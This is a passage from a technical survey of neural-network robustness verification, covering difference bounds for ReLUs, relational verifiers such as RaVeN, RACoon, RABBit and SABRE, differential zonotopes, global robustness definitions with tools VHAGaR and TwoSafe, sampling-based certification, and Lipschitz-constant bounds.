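Take a neuron that receives z = w·x + b in one run and z′ = w·x′ + b in the other. Subtracting gives

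z − z′ = w·(x − x′).

The constant b cancels, and the difference passes through the weights without any approximation.

The ReLU does need an approximation. Let d = z − z′. ReLU never decreases, and it never rises faster than its input, so ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) always lies between 0 and d. It equals d when z and z′ are both positive, and 0 when both are negative. Now suppose d lies in [l, u]. If l and u have the same sign, 0 and d already serve as linear limits. If l is negative and u is positive, the limits bend at d = 0, and the tightest straight lines are

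l·(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) ≤ u·(d − l)/(u − l).

The upper line rises from 0 at d = l to u at d = u, and the lower line rises from l to 0.

At d = 0 the true difference is 0, but the upper line is at −l·u/(u − l). The straight-line bound on a single ReLU has an error of the same form, but its l and u bound the neuron's value over the whole input region. Here they bound only the difference d, so the error is small for nearby inputs, even in a large region.

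In the example network, let Δ1 and Δ2 be the differences in x1 and x2, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The first neuron is always active, so it contributes exactly Δ1 + Δ2. For the second neuron, d = Δ1 − Δ2, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Method | Upper limit on the output difference | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for each run | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| Interval differences | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.4 |
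| Linear rule | (Δ1 + Δ2) + d/2 + 0.1 = 1.5·Δ1 + 0.5·Δ2 + 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Split, case d ≥ 0 | (Δ1 + Δ2) + d = 2·Δ1 | 0.2 |
| Split, case d ≤ 0 | (Δ1 + Δ2) + 0 | 0.2 |

The bound of 0.2 is exact, and the split needs only two cases, compared with four for the product network.

Linear bounds on the product network gave 0.7. They lead to the same expression as the linear rule, but with a constant of 0.5 instead of 0.1. If the inputs ranged from 0 to 10, that constant would grow to 5 and the bound to 5.2, while the difference rule would still give 0.3.

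### Difference variables in the hidden layers

Katz and colleagues had encoded global robustness with two copies of the network connected only at their inputs and outputs. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) added two difference variables for every hidden neuron, one before its ReLU and one after, and replaced the second copy's ReLU with the difference rule.

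These variables let the method cut the network into pieces. For each neuron, it solves a small optimization problem over only the last two or three layers up to that neuron. The solution bounds both the neuron's value and the difference in that value between the two runs, and these bounds become the input ranges for the next piece. Without the difference variables, the first cut would remove the connection between the runs. On a small network whose true maximum difference is 0.2, cutting gave a bound of 1.5 without the variables and 0.3 with them. To regain some accuracy, the method exactly encodes the ReLUs that could introduce the largest errors.

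Wang and colleagues compared the new method with two exact ones, Reluplex and a MILP, on small networks that predict fuel consumption. With 32 hidden neurons, the new method took 5 seconds, the MILP took 74 seconds, and Reluplex did not finish in 24 hours. With 64, the new method took 50 seconds and neither exact method finished in 24 hours. Where the exact answer was known, the new method's bounds were 13% to 40% too high.

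The largest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, had 5,824 hidden neurons and took 3.5 hours. Nobody knows the exact answer for the digit classifiers, but the bounds were 1.7 to 2.9 times the largest change that an attack on the data set could produce. These bounds hold over the entire input domain.

They also used the method in a safety argument for a simulated cruise control. Its network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. If no pixel value changes by more than 2/255, the estimate changes by at most 0.0568. Adding the network's ordinary error of up to 0.0730 gives 0.1298, and their analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe for errors up to 0.14. But 0.0730 is only the largest error on the collected images, so this part of the argument relies on testing. In simulations with pixel changes of up to 10/255, about 17% of the runs became unsafe.

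### One change applied to many inputs

Later methods handle more than two runs, mainly because of universal adversarial perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every input, such as a fixed noise pattern in every camera frame. An ordinary attack computes a separate small change for each image, so the attacker must know the image in advance. Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore consider universal perturbations the more realistic threat.

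For k inputs x₁, …, x_k, the quantity to bound is the worst-case accuracy:

(1/k) · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the number of inputs xᵢ for which f(xᵢ + δ) has the correct class.

Counting the inputs proved locally robust gives a lower limit on how many survive. This undercounts the survivors because the changes that cause errors on different inputs may be incompatible.

Suppose that in the example network the correct answer is "yes" for A = (0.55, 0.2) and "no" for B = (0.45, 0.2). The attacker applies the same shift to both inputs, changing each coordinate by up to 0.1. If δ1 is the shift in x1, the outputs are 1.1 + 2·δ1 for A and 0.9 + 2·δ1 for B. A gets the wrong answer when δ1 is below −0.05, and B gets the wrong answer when δ1 is at least 0.05. Neither input is locally robust, so separate proofs guarantee an accuracy of 0%. But no single shift makes both answers wrong, so the true worst-case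 accuracy is 50%.

Difference bounds can prove this. For any shift δ, the inputs A + δ and B + δ differ by exactly (0.1, 0). The first neuron then differs by 0.1 and the second by between 0 and 0.1, so A's output is always higher than B's. Both answers would be wrong only if A's output were below 1 and B's were at least 1, which is impossible. This works even when the inputs are far apart, as long as their difference is known.

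### RaVeN and RACoon

RaVeN, the verifier by Banerjee and colleagues, first applies an ordinary verifier to each run to bound the individual neurons, then computes difference bounds for every pair of runs. The individual bounds often tighten the difference bounds at ReLUs. For example, if a neuron is active in one run and inactive in the other, the difference in its outputs is its value in the active run, negated if that run is the one being subtracted. When several bounds apply, RaVeN keeps the tightest.

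Their example uses a network with two hidden neurons and the inputs (14, 11) and (11, 14), with the same shift of up to 6 in each coordinate applied to both. One neuron subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its value before the ReLU always differs by 6 between the runs. The difference rule therefore limits the difference after the ReLU to 6, while bounding each run separately allows a difference of 20.625.

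RaVeN passes the linear constraints from all layers to a MILP solver. Only the encoding of the output property uses integer variables, so their number does not grow with the hidden layers. In the example, the goal is to prove that at least one of the two inputs always has a non-negative margin. An earlier method by Zeng and colleagues links the runs only at the inputs and gives a lower bound of −5.306 on the larger margin. Adding constraints at every layer raises this bound to −1.564, and adding difference bounds raises it to 0, which completes the proof.

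The cost grows quickly with the number of runs. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, and every pair adds constraints at every layer.

RACoon avoids this cost by relating the runs through their final bounds instead of through each neuron. For every run, a verifier can compute a linear lower bound on the margin, aᵢ + Lᵢ·δ, where δ is the common shift. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, combine these bounds using weights λᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. If the weighted average of the margins is never negative, at least one margin is non-negative for every shift. The smallest possible average has a simple formula:

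Σᵢ λᵢ·aᵢ − ε·Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢ·Lᵢⱼ|,

where j runs over the input coordinates.

For A and B above, the margins are 0.1 + 2·δ1 and 0.1 − 2·δ1. Each can fall to −0.1. With equal weights, the δ1 terms cancel and the average is always 0.1, so at least one answer is always correct.

The linear bounds also have adjustable slopes, since ReLU(z) ≥ α·z holds for any α between 0 and 1. Ordinary verifiers choose the slopes that work best for each run alone. RACoon uses gradient descent to adjust the slopes and weights of several runs together. The result is sound even if gradient descent doesn't find the best values, because every permitted choice gives a valid bound.

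Banerjee and Singh report guaranteed accuracies up to 16.5 percentage points higher than those from Zeng and colleagues' method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they report accuracies up to 22 points higher. Each MNIST problem had 20 images and each CIFAR-10 problem had 10.

### Splitting into cases

*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, by Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, adds branch and bound, which RaVeN and RACoon lack. When the bounds are too loose, the method splits the problem on the signs of individual neurons in individual runs.

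Splitting several runs into cases jointly lets the verifier use the connection between them in every case, but it leaves fewer cases for each run. With time for 1,024 cases and two runs, a joint search covers about 32 cases per run, since every case of one run combines with every case of the other, while separate searches cover 512 per run. RABBit uses a joint search to look for groups of inputs that no single perturbation can make the network misclassify all at once, and separate searches to tighten the linear bounds for each run. A MILP then combines the results.

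The table gives the guaranteed accuracy, in percent, for three of the nine networks in the main comparison. Each problem used 50 images that the network classified correctly without a perturbation, and each tool had up to 50 minutes.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, each image separately | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 62.2 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, robust training (DiffAI) | 53.8 | 51.6 | 59.8 |
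| MNIST, robust training (CITRUS) | 73.0 | 44.6 | 74.6 |

α,β-CROWN did better than RACoon on all nine networks, although it ignores the connection between the images. RABBit did best on all nine, beating the best existing tool by 0.6 to 4.8 points. Splitting therefore accounts for most of RABBit's advantage over RACoon on many of these networks, and using the connection between runs adds a few points.

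SABRE, the 2026 tool by Fukuda and colleagues, splits on the sign of a neuron's difference, as in the two-case proof above. It first runs RaVeN and splits only if RaVeN fails. To choose a neuron, it estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound, using values it has already computed.

They tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. For comparison, they built a variant that uses the same kind of estimate but splits individual neurons.

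| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting differences (SABRE) | Added by splitting individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 98 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39%. The choice of neuron matters a lot, since splitting on randomly chosen differences added only 116 problems instead of 204. The image problems cover much smaller regions than the tests by Wang and colleagues. Each concerns pairs of inputs in which no pixel differs from its value in one original image by more than 12/256.

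CIFAR-10 is the exception in the table. When paired inputs could differ by only 1/256 per pixel, SABRE added 5 problems and individual splitting added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and individual splitting added 4. This fits the error formula, because the difference rule is already nearly exact for very close inputs, so splitting on a difference gains little. The errors for individual neurons remain because they depend on the size of the region. Fukuda and colleagues also point out that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons than the other image networks.

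SABRE is not complete. Even after it fixes the sign of every difference, its ReLU rule only bounds the output difference between 0 and the input difference d. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, returns x, so its outputs differ by at most 0.1 when its inputs do. But the difference rule allows the first term to rise by 0.1 while the second falls by 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.2. Splitting on the differences does not improve this bound, but splitting on the signs of the individual neurons reduces it to 0.1.

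RaVeN, RACoon, RABBit and the method by Wang and colleagues are also incomplete. An exact MILP of the whole product network is complete, but it could not handle 64 neurons within a day.

### Differential zonotopes

Zonotopes can also keep the runs connected, without an optimization solver. The symbols e1, e2, … are numbers between −1 and 1 that scale a zonotope's directions, and the coefficients of one symbol form a generator. Weighted sums transform a zonotope exactly, and each unstable ReLU adds a new symbol for its approximation error. A value's upper and lower limits are its centre plus and minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

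Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, compute three zonotopes in parallel, one for each run and one for the difference. They developed the method to compare two networks on the same input, a problem Paulsen and colleagues had earlier approached with difference bounds in the tools ReluDiff and NeuroDiff. The method also works for one network and two inputs.

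In the example, let x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2. The other input is x1′ = x1 − 0.1·e3 and x2′ = x2 − 0.1·e4. The second neuron is unstable, so it adds the error symbols e5 for the first run, e6 for the second run and e7 for the difference. With the narrowest error terms, and using the fact that both inputs lie in the unit square, the coefficients at the output are:

| | Centre | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 | e5 | e6 | e7 |
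|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x′) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f(x) − f(x′) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last row bounds the difference by 0.3, as the linear rule does. Subtracting the row for f(x′) from the row for f(x) gives a looser bound of 0.7. The symbols e1 and e2 cancel, but the errors e5 and e6 do not, because the two approximations could err in opposite directions. The difference zonotope replaces both errors with a smaller one, e7.

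The calculation depends on shared generators, meaning that a symbol stands for the same quantity in all three zonotopes. If the second run had its own symbols in place of e1 and e2, the verifier would treat the inputs as unrelated points. Sharing also matters in later layers, because the difference sometimes depends on the runs' own values. When two networks have different weights, for instance, the rule for a weighted sum becomes

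(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂x′ + b₂) = W₁(x − x′) + (W₁ − W₂)x′ + (b₁ − b₂).

The term (W₁ − W₂)x′ adds the second run's error symbols to the difference, where they can cancel only if each symbol stands for the same thing in every zonotope. Each zonotope gains symbols that the others lack, so the verifier fills in zeros for the missing ones, as in the table. Athavale and colleagues explain that without this alignment, the difference zonotope would be no tighter than the result of subtracting the two separate zonotopes.

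Shared generators also let a verifier combine a condition on one output with a condition on the difference. The verifier treats a pair of outputs as possible only if a single choice of symbol values produces both outputs and their difference. In the table, this requires 0.25·(e5 − e6) = 0.1·e7, so the two approximation errors can differ by at most 0.4, although each ranges from −1 to 1. VeryDiff uses such combined conditions to compare networks, and TwoSafe uses them to verify global robustness. Both check rules that apply only when a network is confident in its answer.

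## Global robustness

The simplest definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to get the same class. No classifier that outputs more than one class can satisfy it. A straight line between two inputs with different classes can be divided into steps no longer than ε. If no step changed the class, the two inputs would have the same class, so at least one step must change it, and the points at either end of that step violate the definition. A smaller ε doesn't help, because it only means more steps.

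The argument assumes that every point on the line is a valid input. Categorical inputs, such as loan type, have no values in between. A 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues describes two fairness verifiers that rely on this by comparing only pairs with the same categorical values. But then the continuous inputs can never change the answer on their own, which is too strict for robustness.

In this section, the example network answers "yes" when its output is at least 1.5, and each input can change by up to 0.1.

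### Definitions that a classifier can satisfy

A usable definition has to permit some class changes near the decision boundary. The (ε, δ) definition, which Fukuda and colleagues and most earlier work use, limits how far the scores can move and ignores the classes, so it can reject harmless changes. With δ = 0.19, the example network fails at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), although the outputs of 2 and 1.8 both mean "yes". Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that such a bound cannot determine whether the class changes. The bound does rule out a change when the output is more than δ from the threshold. With several classes, the margin has to exceed 2δ because two scores can move towards each other.

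Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a class that means "no answer". Their definition of global robustness allows two inputs within ε of each other to get different classes only if the network abstains on at least one of them. A network that always abstains satisfies this definition, so the definition is useful only together with a measure of accuracy. Their networks abstain when the margin is too small for a Lipschitz constant to rule out a change of class.

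Athavale and colleagues use the network's confidence instead. A softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each exp(zⱼ) by the sum of all of them, and the largest of these numbers is the confidence. Their 2024 definition, confidence-based 2-safety, is

for all x, x′: cond(x, x′, ε) and conf f(x) > t ⇒ class f(x) = class f(x′).

For robustness, cond requires each coordinate of the two inputs to differ by at most its tolerance. For fairness, it requires the inputs to differ in their protected attributes and have similar values for everything else. This version is asymmetric because only one of the two inputs needs high confidence. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues added a symmetric version, which applies only if both inputs have confidence above t.

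Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence but, after a small change to the picture, labels it "cat" with 60%. At a threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version is enough for someone who discards every answer below 80%, because they would never act on the "cat" answer, but not for someone who acts on every answer. If a network abstains whenever its confidence is t or lower, the symmetric version is the same as the definition by Leino and colleagues.

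Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin instead of the confidence. They look for the smallest margin above which no permitted change can alter the class, so the user doesn't have to choose a threshold.

The last column of the table treats the example as a classifier whose score for "yes" is the output and whose score for "no" is always 1.5.

| Definition | Requirement for two inputs within ε | Class changes it permits | Example network, ε = 0.1 |
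|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded output change | scores differ by at most δ | any, if the scores move little | holds for δ ≥ 0.2 |
| Abstain class | same class, or at least one abstention | to or from "no answer" | holds if the network abstains on outputs from 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Asymmetric confidence | same class if either confidence is above t | if both confidences are low | holds for t ≥ 0.55 |
| Symmetric confidence | same class if both confidences are above t | if at least one confidence is low | holds for t ≥ 0.525 |
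| Smallest margin | same class if either margin is above δ | if both margins are small | smallest δ is 0.2 |

The same confidence threshold can be strict for one network and weak for another, because their scores can be on different scales. Multiplying both scores in the example by 10 changes no decision, but it increases the margin from 0.2 to 2 and the asymmetric threshold from 0.55 to 0.88.

In the earlier *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020), Sun, Zhang and colleagues search the input space for small isolated patches and thin protrusions of a class's region, where they expect adversarial examples. Tracing these back through a ReLU network takes exponential time, so they designed a network with fewer combinations of neuron states. It divides the neurons of each layer into groups, amplifies the first group whose values are all positive, sets the first all-negative group to zero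 and passes on the rest unchanged. Ten neurons in five groups then have 31 combinations instead of 1,024. The method doesn't apply to ordinary networks, and the user has to decide what counts as small or thin.

### Turning confidence into a linear condition

Most verifiers for ReLU networks cannot handle the exponentials in softmax. But high confidence implies a simple condition on the scores. If class j has confidence above t, then

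1 / (1 + Σ exp(zₗ − zⱼ)) > t,

where the sum runs over all other classes l. The sum must be less than (1 − t)/t. All its terms are positive, so each term must also be less than (1 − t)/t. Taking logarithms gives

zⱼ − zₗ > ln(t/(1 − t)) for every other class l.

The required gap is 0.41 for a confidence of 0.6, 2.20 for 0.9 and 4.60 for 0.99. With two classes, the condition is exact. With more than two, it also admits some inputs with lower confidence. For example, if four other classes each score 2.20 below the winner, the confidence is only 0.69. A verifier that uses the linear condition therefore checks more inputs than necessary. Its proofs remain valid, but its counterexamples may involve inputs below the confidence threshold.

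In 2024 Athavale and colleagues used a less accurate approximation, which replaced softmax with maximum operations and a curve made of 35 straight segments. The approximation can be off by 0.01 with two classes and by 0.34 with five. They added it to a product network and passed the result to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Their networks had at most 50 neurons and used data about people, such as credit applicants. On the German credit data, Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large changes to the inputs. However, a network that never reaches a confidence of 0.75 would also pass.

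### VHAGaR and the smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, computes the smallest safe margin for a given class and type of change. The change can be a small shift in every pixel, an adjustment to brightness or contrast, a black square, a patch of altered pixels, a translation or a rotation.

A MILP cannot encode a claim about all inputs, so VHAGaR instead maximises the margin of x, subject to the condition that a permitted change reduces that margin to zero or less. In the example, the maximum is 0.2. The input (0.85, 0) gives an output of 1.7, and moving it to (0.75, 0) lowers the output to the threshold. For inputs with a larger margin, no permitted change can lower the output that far.

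Each class change the solver finds gives a lower bound on the answer, and each part of the search space it excludes can reduce the upper bound. If the solver runs out of time, the answer is still known to lie between the two bounds.

The MILP contains two exact copies of the network, so it has twice as many 0-or-1 variables. VHAGaR reduces the search by finding neurons whose values in the two copies are related. Suppose a change in brightness adds the same amount to x1 and x2 in the example. Then x1 − x2 stays the same, so the second neuron has the same value in both copies. One variable can serve for both, which leaves two cases instead of four. When the change is a black square, every neuron that receives no pixels from the square has the same value in both copies. If a neuron does receive pixels from the square and their weights are positive, its value cannot rise. The signs of later weights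 often preserve this ordering in the next layers. The difference bounds in the previous section approximate the second copy, but these relations are exact, so VHAGaR finds the exact answer, up to numerical precision, given enough time.

VHAGaR also gives the solver a good lower limit from an attack. Unlike in an ordinary attack, the image is unknown too, so VHAGaR starts from up to 10,000 images with a wide range of margins, some from a data set and some random. It uses gradients to adjust the images and the changes together, raising each image's margin while pushing its changed version into another class. The best result becomes the lower limit. If a neuron is active in more than 95% of the successful attacks, VHAGaR also suggests the active state to the solver as a starting point.

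The dependencies account for most of the speedup. For a 3 × 3 black square on a digit classifier with 550 neurons, three hours of solving the plain MILP only narrowed the answer to between 4% and 24% of the largest possible margin. With the dependencies, the solver found the exact answer, 9%, in 0.9 minutes, and adding the attack did not change the time. Across all tests in this comparison, the attack made VHAGaR 1.7 times faster, and both ideas together made it 78.6 times faster.

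The main experiments used six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. After at most three hours per problem, the average gap between VHAGaR's upper and lower limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. The largest margins any input could reach on these networks ranged from 3.3 to 147. Marabou's average upper limits were above the largest possible margin in all the main tests, so they gave no useful guarantee. VHAGaR also left some wide gaps. When every pixel could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the answer for a clothing-image classifier lay between 30% and 59% of the largest margin.

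VHAGaR can also compute a separate bound for each wrong class. With a 5 × 5 black square in the middle of the image, the 550-neuron network cannot mistake a 5 for a 4 if its margin is above 2. To rule out a 0, the margin has to be above 13.

For the 2,077-neuron digit classifier and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the bound was about 37, a quarter of the largest margin. Softmax converts a margin of 37 to a confidence within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. Such changes can still alter the predicted class of some inputs with almost that margin, so this network fails the asymmetric definition even at a confidence threshold of 0.99.

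### TwoSafe and halo zonotopes

TwoSafe, the 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, checks confidence-based robustness with differential zonotopes. It needs a starting zonotope that contains all permitted pairs of inputs and no others. The previous section's formula for the second input, x1′ = x1 − 0.1·e3, lets x1′ range from −0.1 to 1.1, so a verifier could report a counterexample outside the unit square. Using the same symbols for both inputs is worse, because the proof then covers only pairs of equal inputs.

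TwoSafe divides the permitted change between the two inputs:

x1 = 0.5 + 0.45·p + 0.05·q

x1′ = 0.5 + 0.45·p + 0.05·r

x1 − x1′ = 0.05·q − 0.05·r

The symbols p, q and r each range from −1 to 1. The symbol p sets a common point, and q and r move the two inputs up to 0.05 away from it. Athavale and colleagues call the resulting set of input pairs a halo zonotope, after the small area around each common point. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that this set contains exactly the permitted pairs.

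TwoSafe passes the two runs and their difference through the network. For every two different classes j and k, it then uses a linear program to look for symbol values that satisfy three conditions:

- Class j leads in the first run by at least ln(t/(1 − t)).
- Class k leads in the second run by at least the same amount, or by at least 0 for the asymmetric version.
- The difference between the two outputs agrees with the difference zonotope.

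The property holds if no pair of classes has a solution. In the example, the previous section's difference bound of 0.3 proves asymmetric robustness for confidence above 0.574. The exact threshold is 0.55, and proving a threshold closer to it requires splitting.

The usual way to split the input region is unsound for pairs of inputs. Suppose a verifier cuts the range of x1 at 0.5 and checks the pairs within each half. The input (0.48, 0.98) gives 1.46, a "no", and (0.55, 0.98) gives 1.53, a "yes", but the verifier never compares them because the cut separates them. TwoSafe instead splits the range of a symbol, p. When p is between −1 and 0, x1 ranges from 0 to 0.55 in both inputs, and when p is between 0 and 1, it ranges from 0.45 to 1. These two ranges overlap by 0.1, exactly the permitted change, so every pair lies within at least one of them.

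Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of two hours per problem. The numbers in the last two columns are confidence thresholds.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school results | 4 | 7 | 0.001 and 0.1 | proved at 0.6 | proved at 0.6 |
| Particle classification (LHC) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | proved at 0.9 and 0.99; timed out at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 | proved at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99; timed out at 0.6 and 0.7 |
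| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | proved at 0.7 and 0.99; timed out at 0.6 | proved at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99 |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | proved at all five thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99 | proved at all five thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99 |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | proved at 0.99; timed out at 0.8 and 0.9; ran out of memory at 0.6 and 0.7 | proved at 0.9 and 0.99; counterexample at 0.6; timed out at 0.7 and 0.8 |

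The 2024 method proved only the law school problems. On the others it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples.

Running times depend on more than network size. Each proof for the activity network took less than 13 seconds and needed no splits. Its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier. The ACAS Xu network is smaller, but the symmetric proof at 0.6 took almost two hours and 168,798 splits. The ACAS Xu problems also cover only a small box of inputs.

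A proof is vacuous if no input reaches the confidence threshold. In the example, the highest possible confidence is 0.82, so the network is trivially robust at 0.9. TwoSafe runs a quick check for inputs that reach the threshold and found some for every network except ACAS Xu. The long ACAS Xu proofs may therefore show only that the network never reaches the threshold in this region.

Athavale and colleagues describe their networks as an order of magnitude larger than those in earlier work, which is true only for robustness defined by softmax confidence. VHAGaR, which defines robustness by margins, had already handled a network with 2,077 neurons. For bounded output change, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, put the earlier limit at several thousand neurons. Their tool, GROCET, runs on graphics processors and computes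 bounds that training can reduce directly.

### Inputs that look like noise

These proofs cover all inputs, both meaningful images and images that look like noise, which may never occur in practice. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen argue that restricting the property to meaningful images would require a formal description of those images, which generally doesn't exist.

This reply defends the validity of the proofs, but noise can still make the bounds too high to be useful. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR's upper limits with the largest margin of any image in the data set. The ratio of limit to margin averaged 0.9 and ranged from 0.02 to 3.1. When it is above 1, the guarantee applies to none of the images in the data set.

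On the 550-neuron digit classifier, the images in the data set reach at most 30% of the largest possible margin. For a 5 × 5 black square in the corner, the bound is 9%, so the guarantee covers the more confident images. For shifts of one to three pixels in each direction, the bound is 93%, so the guarantee covers none of them. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen applied the same shifts to 70,000 images from the data set, they found class changes only at margins of up to 19%. Much of the gap between 19% and 93% probably comes from unrealistic images, although real images outside the data set could also change class at margins above 19%.

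### Estimating robustness by sampling

Another option is to model the realistic inputs and accept a statistical guarantee, as Fijalkow and Gupta proposed with image generators. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a probabilistic program, which makes a series of random choices to draw characters that resemble human handwriting. They avoid sampling pixels uniformly at random because the resulting counterexamples may mean nothing to a person. Ideally, the program also draws few characters that lie between two classes, which avoids the problem at the decision boundary without a confidence threshold.

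For each generated character, Li and colleagues estimate what fraction of random small changes alter the network's classification. They then report the share of characters for which this fraction is at most a tolerance τ. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that the estimated share is close to the true one with high probability. If the result for each character is exact, 800 characters are enough to keep the error within five percentage points with 95% probability.

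A fraction of 10⁻¹⁰ is far too small to find by simple sampling, so Li and colleagues combine two methods to get the results for individual characters. The slower one starts with 200 random changes, keeps the 10% that come closest to altering the class, generates new variations of those and repeats. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer. The faster one assumes that the margins after random changes follow a normal distribution and calculates how much of that distribution lies beyond the decision boundary. They ran the slow method on 60 of 800 characters, used those results to calibrate the fast method, and applied it to the other 740.

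On a network for recognising characters from 50 classes, this took just under two hours:

| Tolerated fraction of changes that alter the class | Share of characters within the tolerance |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

The method only needs to run the network, so it works for networks that are too large for VHAGaR or TwoSafe. But the guarantee applies only to characters like those the program draws, and it depends on the estimates for individual characters. Li and colleagues found that the normal distribution fits better for small changes than for large ones. An attacker also doesn't choose changes at random, so an attack that follows the network's gradients may find a change that alters the class even if only one in 10¹⁵ does. Li and colleagues accept such rare failures, arguing that defences that add random noise can reduce the risk.

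## Bounds on the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

K = sup ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x ≠ x′.

A proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant K rules out rare exceptions, which a sampled estimate of robustness can miss. It also proves that, for every ε, changing the input by at most ε changes the output by at most δ = K·ε.

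The Lipschitz constant K depends on how we measure distance. The maximum norm is the largest change in any coordinate, and the Euclidean norm is the straight-line length. For a network with one output, K is the largest size of the gradient. Under the maximum norm, that size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because every input can move by the full amount in whichever direction increases the output. On the unit square, the example network has gradient (2, 0) where x1 > x2 and (1, 1) where x1 < x2. The sum is 2 in both regions, so K = 2.

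### A safe radius for every input

If an output is m away from its decision threshold, any input change smaller than m/K leaves it on the same side. Suppose again that an output of 1 or more means "yes". The input (0.8, 0.2) gives 1.6, so the margin is 0.6 and the safe radius is 0.3. No larger radius is safe, since the output is 1 at (0.5, 0.2) and falls below 1 if x1 drops any further.

With several classes, the differences between scores matter. If K_jk bounds the Lipschitz constant of zⱼ − zₖ, an input of class j is safe within the radius

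min over k ≠ j of (zⱼ − zₖ)/K_jk.

If we know only one constant K for the whole list of scores, the difference between two scores can change by up to 2·K times the distance between inputs in the maximum norm, and √2·K times in the Euclidean norm. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, emphasise that this certificate takes little computation. Once K is known, one run of the network gives both the answer and its safe radius, while an ordinary verifier must solve a new problem for each input.

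The certificate shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct, since a confidently wrong answer also gets a large radius. The distance between two inputs also doesn't reliably measure how much their meaning differs. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change almost every pixel value without changing the subject, while a short extra stroke can turn a 1 into a 7. Brau and colleagues describe a text certificate that measures distance by counting edits, but a single edit turns "now" into "not". The Lipschitz constant K also doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. The functions 2·x1 and −2·x1 have the same K, so K cannot prove monotonicity.

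### Why the product of layer norms is too high

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the Lipschitz constant K exactly is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis later showed that no efficient algorithm can approximate it well in general, assuming that certain logic problems take exponential time. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews both results and the methods that compute upper bounds instead.

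The simplest upper bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the most by which it can enlarge a change, and a ReLU never enlarges one, so

K ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

In the maximum norm, a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Both layers of the example have norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, twice the true Lipschitz constant. Using this bound instead of the true constant reduces the safe radius at (0.8, 0.2) from 0.3 to 0.15.

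The first neuron changes most when both inputs rise, and the second when x1 rises and x2 falls. No single change in the inputs maximizes both neurons' changes, but the product is calculated as if one did.

This error compounds with depth. For example, if ten layers without activation functions each map (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), every two layers double the input, so all ten multiply it by 32, but the product of their norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Blocks with a skip connection, which add their input to their output, have a similar problem. If the layers inside each block have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the block is 2, and the bound for 20 blocks is about a million.

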